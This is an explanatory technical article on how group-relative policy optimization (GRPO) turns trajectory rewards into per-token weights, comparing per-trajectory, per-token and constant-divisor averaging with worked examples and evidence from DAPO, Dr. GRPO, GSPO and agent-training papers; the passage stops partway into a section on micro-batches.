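# Token Averaging and Length Normalization in Group-Relative Policy Optimization: How Long Trajectories Are Weighted

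## How one reward becomes a weight on every token

Group-relative policy optimization (GRPO) is a reinforcement learning method for training large language models. The model makes several attempts at the same task, an automatic check or a second model gives each attempt a reward, and training makes the better attempts more likely and the worse ones less likely. *DeepSeekMath* (Shao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduced the method for mathematics problems. Developers now also use it and its variants for code, search and agents, which are models that use tools to work through a task over many turns.

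A language model writes in tokens (words or pieces of words), and training adjusts the probability of each token. The reward, however, is given to the whole attempt, so GRPO has to turn one number per attempt into an adjustment for each of perhaps ten thousand tokens. The size of each adjustment depends partly on what the code divides by when it averages the token losses into a single number. If it divides by each attempt's own length, a token in a long attempt counts for less than a token in a short one. If it divides by a number that all the attempts share, every token counts equally, and long attempts contribute more to the update because they have more tokens.

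### From rewards to advantages

A *trajectory* is one complete attempt, either a single answer or an agent episode of many turns. Other names for it in papers are response, sequence, rollout and episode. The $G$ trajectories that the model samples for one prompt form a *group*.

Suppose a coding agent makes four attempts at fixing a bug, and a test suite gives a reward of 1 to the two that fix it and 0 to the two that don't. The mean reward is 0.5, so subtracting it leaves +0.5 for each success and −0.5 for each failure. The standard deviation is also 0.5, and dividing by it gives +1 and −1. These are the *advantages*. For trajectory $i$ with reward $r_i$,

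$$A_i = \frac{r_i-\bar r}{s}$$

where $\bar r$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards.

The value is exactly 1 only if the standard deviation uses the divisor $G$, as Lambert defines it in *Lecture 4* of his course on post-training. His sample code uses PyTorch's default function, which divides by $G-1$ and would give ±0.87 here. The difference doesn't affect anything below.

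When a group has unequal numbers of successes and failures, the rarer outcome gets the larger advantage in absolute value. One success among four gets an advantage of +1.73, and each of the three failures gets −0.58. If all four succeed or all four fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. All trajectories in a group share one standard deviation, so dividing by it changes how much each prompt counts relative to other prompts but not how trajectories compare within the group. Some researchers also want to drop that division, but that dispute is separate from the one about length.

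The group mean replaces the value model, a second network that GRPO's predecessor, proximal policy optimization (PPO), trains to predict at each token how much reward is still to come. Shao and colleagues point out that this network is typically about as large as the model itself, and that it is hard to make accurate at every token when only the last token has a reward. GRPO instead compares each attempt's reward with the average for its group. This requires sampling more answers per question; Shao and colleagues drew 64.

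The last step crudely gives every token in trajectory $i$ the same advantage $A_i$. A false start in a successful attempt gets +1 along with the line that fixed the bug, and a correct diagnosis in a failed attempt gets −1. The method relies on training over many groups to correct this, since helpful tokens should appear more often in successes than in failures. Shao and colleagues also tried rewarding each reasoning step, with a token's advantage being the sum of the normalized rewards from the steps that follow it. Most later work, including the debate over averaging, uses a single reward per trajectory.

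### The score, the importance ratio and clipping

An advantage determines how strongly to change a token's probability and whether to raise or lower it. The direction in which the parameters move comes from the *score*, the gradient of the token's log-probability given the prompt and everything before it. This score is unrelated to the grade the attempt receives. It is a vector with one entry for each model parameter, and a small step along it makes the token more likely. The parameters move along the score when the advantage is positive and against it when the advantage is negative. If the model was already almost certain to write a token, the score is close to zero, so even a large weight on that token changes the parameters little.

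The probability of a trajectory is the product of its token probabilities, so its logarithm is a sum, and the gradient of that logarithm is the sum of the tokens' scores. In an agent episode, the environment's replies also affect the trajectory, but Lambert (2026) shows in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that their probabilities drop out of the gradient because they do not depend on the model's parameters. The trajectory length $T_i$ should therefore count only the tokens that the model wrote. Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer*, the documentation for one open-source implementation, describes length statistics that exclude tool output.

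Sampling is slow, so training often takes more than one gradient step on the same batch of trajectories. Lambert puts common practice at one to four. After the first step, though, the model is no longer quite the model that wrote the trajectories, and the *importance ratio* corrects for the gap:

$$\rho_{i,t} = \frac{\text{probability of the token under the current model}}{\text{probability of the token under the model that sampled it}}$$

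The ratio is 1 on the first step and drifts from there. *Clipping* limits how far the drift can go. For each token, GRPO maximizes

$$\min\big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big)$$

where a typical $\varepsilon$ is 0.2 and the token loss is this quantity with a minus sign. Take a token that had probability 0.30 at sampling time. If its advantage is positive, the gradient pushes it up until it passes 0.36 and then vanishes. If its advantage is negative, the gradient vanishes below 0.24. Clipping removes the gradient only when the token has already moved far enough in the intended direction; a token that has drifted the wrong way still gets its full correction.

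How much the ratios and clipping matter depends on the number of updates per batch. With one update, the default at Hugging Face, every ratio equals 1 and the clipped objective reduces to the plain one. *DAPO* (Yu et al., 2025), a large open training system for mathematical reasoning, made 16 updates for each round of sampling, so the ratios differed from 1 in later updates. The original GRPO objective also includes a penalty for diverging from a reference model. Many recent systems, including DAPO, omit this penalty, as do the formulas below.

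### The averaging rule as a choice of weights

Each token now has a loss, and the code must reduce thousands of them to one number. On the first step after sampling, the gradient that comes out always has the same form:

$$g = \sum_{i=1}^{G}\sum_{t=1}^{T_i} w_i\,A_i\,u_{i,t}$$

Here $u_{i,t}$ is the score of token $t$ in trajectory $i$. It is the gradient, with respect to the parameters $\theta$, of the log-probability that the model $\pi_\theta$ gives to that token, $o_{i,t}$, after the prompt $q$ and the earlier tokens $o_{i,<t}$. The *aggregation rule*, which is how the code averages or sums token losses, amounts to a choice of $w_i$. On later steps, each term is also multiplied by its importance ratio and clipped terms become zero, but $w_i$ does not change because clipped tokens still count towards the length.

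| Aggregation rule | How it works | Weight $w_i$ on each token |
|---|---|---|
| Per-trajectory averaging (original GRPO) | average over the tokens of each trajectory, then over trajectories | $\dfrac{1}{G\,T_i}$ |
| Per-token averaging (DAPO) | add up all tokens in the group and divide by their number | $\dfrac{1}{\sum_j T_j}$ |
| Constant divisor (Dr. GRPO) | add up all tokens and divide by $G$ times a fixed token budget $L$ | $\dfrac{1}{G\,L}$ |

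The third rule comes from *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which introduced Dr. GRPO, short for "GRPO Done Right". DAPO also loosens the upper clipping limit and filters prompts, and Dr. GRPO also drops the division by the standard deviation, but the table includes only their averaging rules.

The documentation page for verl, another training library, is titled *Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO)*. It lists the original rule as "seq-mean-token-mean" and the DAPO rule as "token-mean", which is the default. A third option, "seq-mean-token-sum", sums the token losses in each trajectory and averages the totals, which is the constant-divisor rule with $L$ set to 1.

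Two other papers reach the same reduction. *HISPO* (Lai-Dang and Shin, 2026) lists the coefficient on each token's score for several methods, and its entries for GRPO and DAPO are the first two weights above times the advantage and the importance ratio. *λ-GRPO* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) starts from the per-token average and multiplies each trajectory by a function $f$, which is 1 for DAPO, $\mu/T_i$ for GRPO and $\mu$ for Dr. GRPO, where $\mu$ is the mean length in the group. Since $\sum_j T_j = G\mu$, the GRPO weight is $1/(G\,T_i)$, as in the table, and the Dr. GRPO weight is $1/G$, which is again the case $L=1$.

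Within a group, Dr. GRPO differs from DAPO only by a common factor, so Wang and colleagues conclude that it is not a distinct aggregation rule and leave it out of their experiments. But the factor varies across groups. If one group has 32,000 tokens in total and another has 8,000, DAPO's per-token rule, applied group by group, weights a token in the second group four times as heavily, while Dr. GRPO's constant divisor treats the two groups alike. Much real code pools tokens differently, so you can't always tell from a paper's formula how a given training run weighted them. For example, *Loss Types*, from the documentation of SWIFT, a third library, defines the per-token sum over all samples in a batch. Every token in the batch then gets the same weight, and the difference from the constant divisor appears between batches instead.

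Lambert includes a small script that computes these weights. It sets up two trajectories of 4 and 7 tokens, gives every token an advantage of 2, and uses PyTorch to compute the derivative of the loss with respect to each importance ratio. Under per-trajectory averaging, each token in the short trajectory gets 0.25 and each token in the long one gets 0.143, which is the advantage times $1/(2\cdot4)$ and $1/(2\cdot7)$. With a constant divisor of 7, all eleven tokens get 0.143. Under per-token averaging, all eleven get 0.091, or 1/11 (the script leaves out the advantage in this case). Lambert also warns that the balance between short and long trajectories can flip under gradient accumulation, where the code processes a batch in pieces and sums the gradients.

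### Four trajectories of unequal length

Length gaps in real training are large enough to do harm, unlike a gap between 4 and 7 tokens. Shao and colleagues capped answers at 1,024 tokens, whereas Yu and colleagues set an expected maximum of 16,384 and allowed up to 20,480. Agent episodes can also differ in length by large factors because some attempts take many more turns than others.

Suppose that, of the four attempts at the bug, one success takes 3,000 tokens and the other takes 12,000. The longer success spends 9,000 tokens on setup (reading the code, reproducing the bug, and writing a test that triggers it) and 3,000 on the payoff, which is the fix. One failure takes 3,000 tokens and the other takes 14,000. The group has 32,000 tokens in total, with a mean of 8,000 per attempt, and the token budget $L$ is 16,000. The example keeps the advantages at +1 and −1 under every rule so that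 only the averaging differs, although the actual Dr. GRPO method would give ±0.5.

A second quantity is useful next to the weight on a token. The *trajectory share* is the fraction of the group's total loss weight that falls on one trajectory, before multiplying by its advantage:

$$\text{share}_i = \frac{w_i T_i}{\sum_j w_j T_j}$$

The weights in this table are in units of $10^{-5}$.

| Trajectory | Advantage | Tokens | Token weight, per-trajectory | Token weight, per-token | Token weight, constant | Share, per-trajectory | Share, other two rules |
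|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short success | +1 | 3,000 | 8.33 | 3.13 | 1.56 | 25% | 9.4% |
| Long success | +1 | 12,000 | 2.08 | 3.13 | 1.56 | 25% | 37.5% |
| Short failure | −1 | 3,000 | 8.33 | 3.13 | 1.56 | 25% | 9.4% |
| Long failure | −1 | 14,000 | 1.79 | 3.13 | 1.56 | 25% | 43.8% |

Per-trajectory averaging gives each success a quarter of the group's weight and divides it equally among that success's tokens. The long success has four times as many tokens as the short one, so each token in the short success gets four times as much weight. Under either of the other rules, tokens in the two successes get equal weight, so the long success gets 37.5% of the group's weight and the short one gets 9.4%.

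Per-trajectory and per-token averaging both distribute a total weight of 1, so the long success's values of 2.08 and 3.13 can be compared directly. Moving from the first rule to the second multiplies a trajectory's weight by its length divided by the group mean, here 12,000/8,000, or 1.5, so trajectories longer than the mean gain weight and shorter ones lose it. The constant divisor distributes a total of only 0.5, because the budget is twice the mean length. This is the only reason its value for the long success, 1.56, is half of 3.13 and falls below 2.08. As a share of the total, the long success gets the same weight as under per-token averaging. Liu and colleagues remark that other constants also work and change the size of the gradient. A fixed overall factor acts much like a change of learning rate, and Adam-family optimizers, which most of these systems use, largely cancel it.

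The table also shows why the terms "equal weight" and "length bias" get confusing. When lengths differ, no rule can give every response an equal share and every token an equal weight, and authors don't always say which of the two they mean. Wang and colleagues, for instance, write in their abstract that in GRPO longer responses "contribute disproportionately to gradient updates", which sounds like too much weight, but their own factor $\mu/T_i$ shrinks as a response gets longer.

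Researchers disagree about which weighting is right, and possibly none is. Yu et al. and Liu et al. both reject the original rule, but for different reasons, and they propose different replacements. Others defend the original rule.

The 9,000 tokens of setup in the long success earn no reward themselves, but without them the agent might never have reached the fix. None of the three weights depends on the position $t$, so a setup token gets the same weight as a payoff token in the same trajectory. But setup often makes a trajectory long, and the rules weight long trajectories differently. The choice of divisor may therefore partly determine whether training strengthens an agent's habit of preparing carefully or gradually weakens it in favour of quick successes.

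## The case for giving every trajectory equal weight

Defenders of the original GRPO rule argue that each attempt at a task should count equally in the update, because the reward is for a single outcome, however many tokens the model spent on it. The rule averages the loss per trajectory, so every trajectory gets the same share of the loss weight.

Equal weighting dates from the original GRPO objective in *DeepSeekMath*, which gives each token the weight $1/(G\,T_i)$. The paper gives no argument for dividing by $T_i$. The same division appears in its general gradient formula for supervised fine-tuning, PPO and GRPO, so it looks more like a convention than a deliberate choice.

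Fan, Feng and colleagues (2026) explicitly defend per-trajectory averaging in an appendix to *EviRover*. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model to find things in images that it can't identify at a glance, such as a tiny object in a cluttered scene or a person whom the question describes only indirectly. The agent can crop the image, search the web and run code before it answers, so some attempts are much longer than others. They started from a GRPO variant that averages per token and switched it to per-trajectory averaging. *Long-MDR* (2026), which trains research agents, makes the same choice so that a longer attempt doesn't count for more just because it has more tokens.

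Weighting trajectories equally takes some care with agents, because training code may store one trajectory as several separate blocks of text. *TreeFlex* (2026) notes that averaging within each block and then over blocks gives a trajectory more weight the more blocks it has. To weight trajectories equally, the code has to average over all of the model's tokens in each trajectory first, then average across trajectories.

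### The balance between successes and failures

GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward, so the advantages in a group sum to zero. Per-trajectory averaging multiplies every advantage by the same $1/G$, so the sum stays zero. Per-token averaging multiplies each advantage by the trajectory's share of the tokens, $T_i/\sum_j T_j$, which makes the sum positive if the trajectories with positive advantages tend to be longer, and negative if they tend to be shorter.

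Fan and colleagues work out by how much. Leaving aside the common divisor, the positive weight minus the negative weight is $\sum_i T_iA_i$. Because the mean advantage is zero, the covariance between length and advantage is

$$\text{Cov}(T,A)=\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i}(T_i-\bar T)\,A_i=\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i}T_iA_i$$

where $\bar T$ is the mean length, and the term containing it vanishes because the advantages sum to zero. Therefore

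$$\sum_{A_i>0}T_iA_i-\sum_{A_i<0}T_i|A_i|=G\,\text{Cov}(T,A)$$

In the bug-fixing example, the two successes total 15,000 tokens and the two failures total 17,000. With advantages of +1 for each success and −1 for each failure, the length-weighted sum of advantages is −2,000, which is the group size of four times the covariance of −500 between advantage and length. DAPO's token averaging gives the successes 46.9% of the weight and the failures 53.1%, in proportion to their shares of the 32,000 tokens. Dr. GRPO's constant divisor gives the same split, so the argument against DAPO's averaging applies equally to Dr. GRPO's.

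Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Balanced Aggregation*, reach an equivalent result for rewards of 0 and 1, and call the imbalance *sign-length coupling*. If $k$ of the $G$ attempts succeed, each success has an advantage of $\sqrt{(G-k)/k}$ and each failure has $-\sqrt{k/(G-k)}$. Each side then totals $\sqrt{k(G-k)}$ in absolute value. Weighting by tokens multiplies each total by that side's mean length:

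$$\sum_i T_iA_i=\sqrt{k(G-k)}\;\big(\bar T_+-\bar T_-\big)$$

Here $\bar T_+$ is the mean length of the successes and $\bar T_-$ is the mean length of the failures. In the example these are 7,500 and 8,500 and the square root is 2, which gives −2,000 again. The ratio of negative to positive weight is therefore $\bar T_-/\bar T_+$. If failures are on average twice as long as successes, they get twice the total weight, however many of each there are.

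The covariance form also covers graded rewards. Most of EviRover's rewards are graded, for instance by how much the agent's box overlaps the correct one. Fan and colleagues point out that the imbalance can then arise even if long attempts don't do badly more often, as long as the bad ones among them have larger negative advantages.

The covariance can also be positive. If weak attempts end early and good ones take many steps, per-token averaging gives the successes extra weight. Defenders of equal weighting worry about the opposite case, where an agent that is making no progress keeps searching until it runs out of budget.

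That case occurs in practice, at least in mathematics. On the first step after sampling, when every importance ratio is 1, the per-token loss equals $-\text{Cov}(T,A)/\bar T$, which is +0.0625 in the example, and the per-trajectory loss is zero. Huang and colleagues plotted the loss while training Qwen2.5-Math-7B, whose wrong answers were longer than its right ones. The loss stayed far above zero under per-token averaging and close to zero under per-trajectory averaging. The plot confirms the imbalance but doesn't show that it does harm, and per-token averaging still reached a slightly higher peak accuracy on this model.

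### The effective number of trajectories

Per-token averaging can also concentrate an update on a few long attempts. If $q_i$ is the share of trajectory $i$, a common measure of concentration is the effective number of trajectories:

$$G_{\text{eff}}=\frac{1}{\sum_i q_i^2}=\frac{\big(\sum_i T_i\big)^2}{\sum_i T_i^2}=\frac{G}{1+\text{CV}^2}$$

CV is the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of the lengths divided by their mean. The last step holds because the mean of the squared lengths is $\bar T^2(1+\text{CV}^2)$. The effective number is $G$ when all trajectories have equal shares, as they always do under per-trajectory averaging, and it falls toward 1 as one trajectory's share approaches 100%.

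The lengths in the example have a mean of 8,000 and a standard deviation of about 5,050, so CV² is 0.40 and the effective number is 2.86 out of 4. A single very long attempt can reduce the effective number by a much larger proportion. EviRover's training samples eight attempts per prompt. If seven are equally long and the eighth is ten times as long, the eighth gets 59% of the weight and the effective number drops to 2.7 out of 8.

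Fan and colleagues describe this as size-biased sampling, because the update weights each trajectory in proportion to its length, as though the model had produced long ones more often than it did. They see no general reason for this weighting. A trajectory's length depends on the agent's behaviour, and repeated inspections, failed searches and redundant steps all add tokens.

The effective number measures how concentrated the weights are, not how strongly each attempt moves the model. A trajectory contributes its weight times the *average* of its token scores, and that average tends to be smaller for longer trajectories because scores that point in different directions partly cancel. If the scores were uncorrelated and similar in size, the average over the long success's 12,000 tokens would be about half as large as the average over the short success's 3,000. The long success would then move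 the parameters about half as far as the short one under equal trajectory weights, and about twice as far under equal token weights. "One attempt, one vote" therefore describes the coefficients in the loss, and neither rule gives the two attempts equal influence on the model.

### Whether long failures flatten the policy

If failures outweigh successes, more of each update goes into making the tokens the model sampled less likely. Fan and colleagues argue that this tends to flatten the policy, spreading probability more evenly over the possible next tokens.

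The model gives every candidate token a number, its logit, and the softmax function converts the logits into probabilities. Suppose the model sampled token $a$. For a gradient step of size $\eta$ taken directly on the logits, the gap between the logit of $a$ and that of any other candidate $j$ changes by

$$\Delta(z_a-z_j)=\eta A\,\big(1-\pi(a)+\pi(j)\big)$$

With a negative advantage this is always below zero, so $a$ becomes less likely relative to every alternative. Suppose three candidates have probabilities of 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05, and the model picks the first in an attempt that later fails. With $A=-1$ and $\eta=1$, a far larger step than real training takes, the probabilities become 0.74, 0.20 and 0.06. If this happens at thousands of positions in a long failure, the model's probabilities become more evenly spread at many of them, including ones where its usual choice was fine.

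As Fan and colleagues state, the argument holds only if the sampled token was already fairly likely. If the model had sampled the third candidate instead, the same step would have given 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01, a sharper distribution than before. Likely tokens are sampled more often, but penalizing an unlikely one changes the logits more. If the advantage did not depend on which token the model sampled, these two effects would cancel exactly in the expected change to the logits. Extra weight on failures is therefore not enough by itself to flatten the policy. The outcome depends on things the derivation leaves out, such as which tokens the failures contain and how many updates the code makes on each batch.

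Fan and colleagues argued for per-trajectory averaging but did not compare it with per-token averaging in any experiment. Their finished agent scored about 30 points above its starting model on their benchmark, but about 23 of those points came from supervised fine-tuning and only about 7 from reinforcement learning. The results do not show how much of that 7-point gain, if any, came from the averaging rule.

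Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran a test of this kind on a related method in *FlashREINFORCE*, done at NVIDIA. They train agents on one attempt per prompt, so they have no group to compare against and instead subtract the mean reward of the whole batch. They derive the same covariance and choose per-trajectory averaging because of it. To check this choice, they took a tool-using 7-billion-parameter model after 900 training steps and trained it for about 150 more under each rule.

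| | Reward | Mean length (tokens) | Tool calls per attempt | Attempts cut off at the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At step 900 | 0.430 | 2,573 | 3.87 | 18.8% |
| Per-trajectory averaging | 0.477 | 2,518 | 4.01 | 17.2% |
| Per-token averaging | 0.403 | 3,947 | 2.18 | 45.3% |

The reward hardly fell under per-token averaging, but nearly half of the attempts hit the token limit, so Hu and colleagues judged the run no longer trainable. This is the best evidence here for the defenders' worry about long failures. However, the comparison doesn't measure how flat the policy became, so it can't confirm the mechanism that Fan and colleagues propose.

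It also applies only partly to GRPO. A batch mean compares attempts at different prompts, and hard prompts plausibly produce both more failures and longer attempts. Comparing attempts at the same prompt removes that source of covariance. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that a group mean may cancel the imbalance when responses to a prompt have similar lengths. In their controlled comparison, batch and group means performed about equally well, but both arms used per-trajectory averaging, so the comparison doesn't show whether per-token averaging would also have failed with a group mean.

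### GSPO's length-normalized ratio

Group sequence policy optimization (GSPO) takes the idea of the trajectory as the unit a step further. Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Group Sequence Policy Optimization*, developed it at Alibaba and used it to train the Qwen3 models. Their principle is that "the unit of optimization objective should match the unit of reward". GRPO rewards whole trajectories but computes and clips an importance ratio for each token. GSPO uses one ratio for the whole trajectory:

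$$s_i=\left(\frac{\pi_\theta(o_i\mid q)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(o_i\mid q)}\right)^{1/T_i}=\exp\left(\frac{1}{T_i}\sum_{t=1}^{T_i}\log\rho_{i,t}\right)$$

The fraction compares the probability of the entire trajectory under the current model with its probability under the model that sampled it. The exponent $1/T_i$ makes $s_i$ the geometric mean of the token ratios. Without the exponent, small changes in token probability would compound with length. If every token became 0.1% more likely, the ratio would be about 20 for a trajectory of 3,000 tokens and about 160,000 for one of 12,000. With the exponent, $s_i$ is 1.001 for both, so a single clipping range works for all lengths.

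The clipping range has to be narrow. Zheng and colleagues clipped the ratio at 0.0003 below 1 and 0.0004 above it, compared with 0.2 and 0.27 for GRPO. A successful trajectory with a ratio of 1.001 would exceed the upper limit, so all of its tokens would drop out of the gradient.

Ignoring clipping, the gradient of GSPO's objective is

$$\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{s_i\,A_i}{G\,T_i}\sum_{t=1}^{T_i}u_{i,t}$$

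where $u_{i,t}$ is the token's score, as before.

Each token again has the weight $1/(G\,T_i)$, now multiplied by a ratio that all tokens in the trajectory share. The $1/T_i$ comes from differentiating the exponent, not from an average over token losses in the objective, so the exponent that keeps the ratio stable also gives every trajectory equal weight. On the first update after sampling, $s_i$ is 1 and the gradient equals GRPO's with per-trajectory averaging.

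Zheng and colleagues compared GRPO and GSPO on a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many subnetworks, or experts. A single update changed about 10% of the experts that such a model used for the same text, which made the token ratios fluctuate. GRPO converged only when the model was forced to reuse its earlier choice of experts. GSPO trained stably without this constraint and scored higher for the same amount of computation, even though it clipped about a hundred times as many tokens. Others have since adopted GSPO for agents. For example, *ACLArena* (2026) uses it for every stage of training on long tasks.

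However, GSPO's success is weak evidence about how to weight long trajectories, because the GRPO baseline in that comparison also averaged per trajectory. The two methods differed in the ratio and the clipping, and even the ratio may not be essential. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) reports a preliminary experiment in which GSPO-style training produced mostly overlapping reward curves with and without the ratio as a weight, which suggests that clipping whole trajectories accounts for most of GSPO's benefit. The normalized ratio also has a theoretical weakness. According to *Rethinking Importance Sampling in LLM Policy Optimization* (2026), the exponent lowers the variance, but the resulting ratio no longer exactly corrects for the change in the model.

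### Small weights on the tokens of long attempts

The standard objection to equal trajectory weights is that they weaken the learning signal from each token in a long response. *From GRPO to DAPO and GSPO*, a 2025 explainer, gives the example of two responses with 200 and 10 tokens, where each token in the short one gets twenty times as much weight. The useful steps in a long, good solution to a hard problem therefore get little reinforcement, and rambling that makes a response long gets little correction.

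The dilution may also change how long the model's responses are, as the Dr. GRPO paper first argued. Tokens in longer answers get a smaller push, upwards if the answer is correct and downwards if it is wrong, which may favor short correct answers and long wrong ones. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (Liu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) applies this argument to GSPO and proposes multiplying each trajectory's loss by its length, which cancels the $1/T_i$.

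Liu, Yin and colleagues' own experiment suggests that the weights only partly explain changes in response length. They trained the same vision-language model with GRPO and with GSPO, changing only the loss function. Responses grew longer under GRPO and shorter under GSPO, although both methods divide by $T_i$. They attribute the difference to clipping. Under GSPO, clipping removed more failures than successes, so the successes, where the weights favour short answers, dominated the update. Under GRPO, successes and failures roughly balance, and the researchers consider the length bias there not very significant. Adding harder mathematics problems to the training data made responses grow longer under GSPO as well.

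Defenders of equal weighting accept that it gives each token in a long trajectory a smaller weight, and they think it should, because each token is a smaller part of one outcome. They argue that if an agent could increase an attempt's share of the update by taking more steps, that share would reflect the agent's habits rather than the value of what it did.

The principle that each outcome deserves one vote is a good answer to the claim that long attempts deserve more weight simply for having more tokens. It is a weaker argument against Dr. GRPO, whose constant divisor arguably gives each attempt one vote too. Dr. GRPO multiplies each attempt's advantage by the sum of its token scores, which is the gradient of the log-probability of the whole attempt, while per-trajectory averaging multiplies it by their mean. The principle doesn't determine whether to use the sum or the mean.

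The reply also works best when the extra length is waste. Fan and colleagues list additional search among the things that lengthen a trajectory without justifying more influence, yet EviRover is meant to teach a model to search when a glance isn't enough. For the supervised stage, they removed many examples that reached an answer directly or after a single search. In the reinforcement learning stage, if one attempt at a question succeeds by a lucky guess and another by a long search, per-trajectory averaging gives each token of the guess more weight than each token of the search.

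## The case for giving every token equal weight

In *DAPO* (March 2025), Yu and colleagues rejected per-trajectory averaging, partly because of how it treats long, successful searches. They used per-token averaging instead, which gives every token the same weight regardless of trajectory length.

Yu and colleagues arrived at this rule while trying to match a published result. DeepSeek had trained Qwen2.5-32B, an open model, to a score of 47% on AIME 2024, a set of 30 problems from a US mathematics competition. Plain GRPO got the same model to only 30%. Yu and colleagues blamed several weaknesses of the method and reached 50% by fixing them one after another, with the new averaging rule as one of the fixes.

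### Good reasoning and gibberish in long answers

Yu and colleagues think that with per-trajectory averaging, a model learns too little from good long answers. A model needs many tokens to check its steps and start again after a mistake, and dividing by the answer's length gives each token a small weight. Their model rarely checked its work early in training and began to do so only later, which suggests that training has to build up this kind of reasoning.

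They also observed that very long answers often contain gibberish or repeated words. The small weight on each token makes the penalty for this too weak. Suppose that in the bug-fixing example, the last 11,000 of the long failure's 14,000 tokens are one phrase in a loop. Under per-trajectory averaging, the attempt has 25% of the group's weight whether the loop runs for 1,000 tokens or 11,000, so the extra 10,000 tokens add nothing to the total penalty. Under per-token averaging, the attempt's share rises from 18% with the shorter loop to 44% with the longer one.

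Loops may be a weaker example than they look, though, because a model that has repeated a phrase several times is usually almost certain to repeat it again. The scores are then close to zero, so much of the extra weight has little effect. It should have more effect on gibberish, where the model had plausible alternatives at each step and the scores are larger.

If some way of writing raises or lowers the reward, Yu and colleagues want training to promote or suppress it equally, whatever the length of the answer. Both complaints rest on this principle, which per-trajectory averaging violates. Suppose the coding agent rereads a file before editing it, once in the short success and once in the long failure. The habit appears in one success and one failure, so the group contains no evidence for or against it. But a token in the short success has a weight of 8.33 (in units of $10^{-5}$) and a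 token in the long failure has 1.79. If the scores are the same in both places, the net push is +6.54 and training strengthens the habit. If the habit had appeared in the long success and the short failure instead, the net push would be −6.25. Under per-token averaging, the two contributions cancel in both cases.

This seems a better argument than the one about dilution. Someone who thinks every attempt should count equally can accept small weights on the tokens of long attempts. It is harder to accept that how strongly training reinforces or discourages a habit should depend on how many unrelated tokens came after it. Giving every token equal weight fixes this but introduces sign-length coupling, where successes and failures no longer balance if their lengths differ.

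### Entropy, length and one point on AIME

The direct evidence in *DAPO* comes from comparing training with and without the change. The paper plots entropy, a measure of how evenly the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens, and the average length of the model's answers. With per-trajectory averaging, both rose to levels that Yu and colleagues consider unhealthy. They associate very high entropy with gibberish and repetition.

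That rise in entropy probably came from the averaging rule and a looser clipping limit together. The averaging rule can't be the whole cause, because plain GRPO also averages per trajectory, and its entropy collapsed in the first experiments, leaving the answers to some prompts nearly identical. Yu and colleagues responded by raising the upper clipping limit from 0.2 to 0.28, which lets the probability of unlikely tokens increase more.

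These curves also bear on the dispute about flattening. Fan and colleagues predicted that extra weight on long failures would tend to raise entropy, but in these curves the rule that adds this weight kept entropy down. The softmax calculation in the previous section allows for both outcomes, since penalizing an unlikely token sharpens the distribution. If long failures are full of gibberish, many of their tokens were unlikely, and penalizing them more heavily should lower entropy. This would explain the difference, but Yu and colleagues don't propose it and their curves can't confirm it.

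The accuracy results come from a cumulative ablation, in which each row keeps all the changes above it. Each score is the average over 32 attempts at each problem.

| Training setup | AIME 2024 score (%) |
|---|---|
| Plain GRPO | 30 |
| + leave answers that hit the length limit out of the loss | 36 |
| + higher upper clipping limit | 38 |
| + gradual penalty for answers over 16,384 tokens | 41 |
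| + per-token averaging | 42 |
| + replace prompts that the model always or never solves | 50 |

Per-token averaging adds one point, the smallest of the five gains. Yu and colleagues acknowledge this, but their main claim is that the change makes training more stable and lets length grow more healthily.

Even the one-point gain is uncertain. Thirty problems with 32 attempts each make 960 answers, so one point is about ten more correct answers. If the answers were independent and each had a 42% chance of being correct, the standard error of a single score would be 1.6 points. The actual standard error is smaller because some problems are much easier than others, but scores also vary between training runs. Yu and colleagues warn that minor changes in data or settings can change results substantially.

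The order of the changes matters too. Two earlier steps already deal with overlong answers, one by ignoring those that hit the limit and the other by lowering their reward, so much of the problem the new averaging rule was supposed to solve may have gone before it was introduced. The rule might have added more than a point if it had come first. The eight points from the last step may also depend partly on the new rule. Separating these effects would require switching the averaging rule alone, both in plain GRPO and in the finished system, and repeating each run a few times.

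The claim about length may not hold in other setups either. *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) reports consistently longer answers with DAPO's token-level loss than with GRPO.

### A model that chooses how long to think

The argument about dilution is strongest where a system is designed to produce both short and long answers. *Learning When to Think* (Kassenaar, Yang and François-Lavet, 2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to begin each answer to a mathematics problem by choosing whether to answer at once, reason briefly, or reason at length. An answer in the immediate mode counts as wrong if it exceeds 1,024 tokens, and one in the brief mode if it exceeds 3,000. The long mode has no such cap. GRPO trains the choice of mode and the reasoning together.

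Kassenaar and colleagues use per-token averaging because dividing by length would weaken learning in the long mode, which exists for the hardest problems. If a correct quick answer has 800 tokens and a correct long one has 8,000, per-trajectory averaging would give each token in the quick answer ten times the weight, including the first token, where the model chooses its mode. The reward already mildly favours brevity, giving 1.14 to the quick answer and 1.00 to the long one at these lengths. A tenfold difference in weight could easily overwhelm that carefully set margin. Dividing by length would also weaken the penalty when the model chooses the long mode and fails, so the model would learn less about that mode from both successes and failures.

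The trained model cut its average answer on a held-out test from 4,796 to 2,811 tokens, while its accuracy fell only from 79.6% to 78.2%. Kassenaar and colleagues compare it with models forced to use a single mode. These comparisons test the value of choosing a mode, but they don't show how much the averaging rule contributed.

Equal token weights remove the dependence on length, but this setup also shows that they don't reflect how much each token matters. The choice of mode is one token among thousands, and it probably matters more than any other token in the answer, yet it gets the same weight. Kassenaar and colleagues mention an earlier system, Thinkless, whose developers gave the equivalent token its own term in the objective so that the answer's other tokens wouldn't outweigh it.

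### Which tokens the code counts

Tokens get equal weight only if they share a denominator, and "all tokens" can mean several things in code. A *mini-batch* is the set of trajectories used for one parameter update, usually from many prompts. When a mini-batch doesn't fit in memory, the code splits it into *micro-batches*, computes a gradient for each, and adds up the gradients before updating the model. Large runs also spread the work over many processors, each with its own micro-batches.

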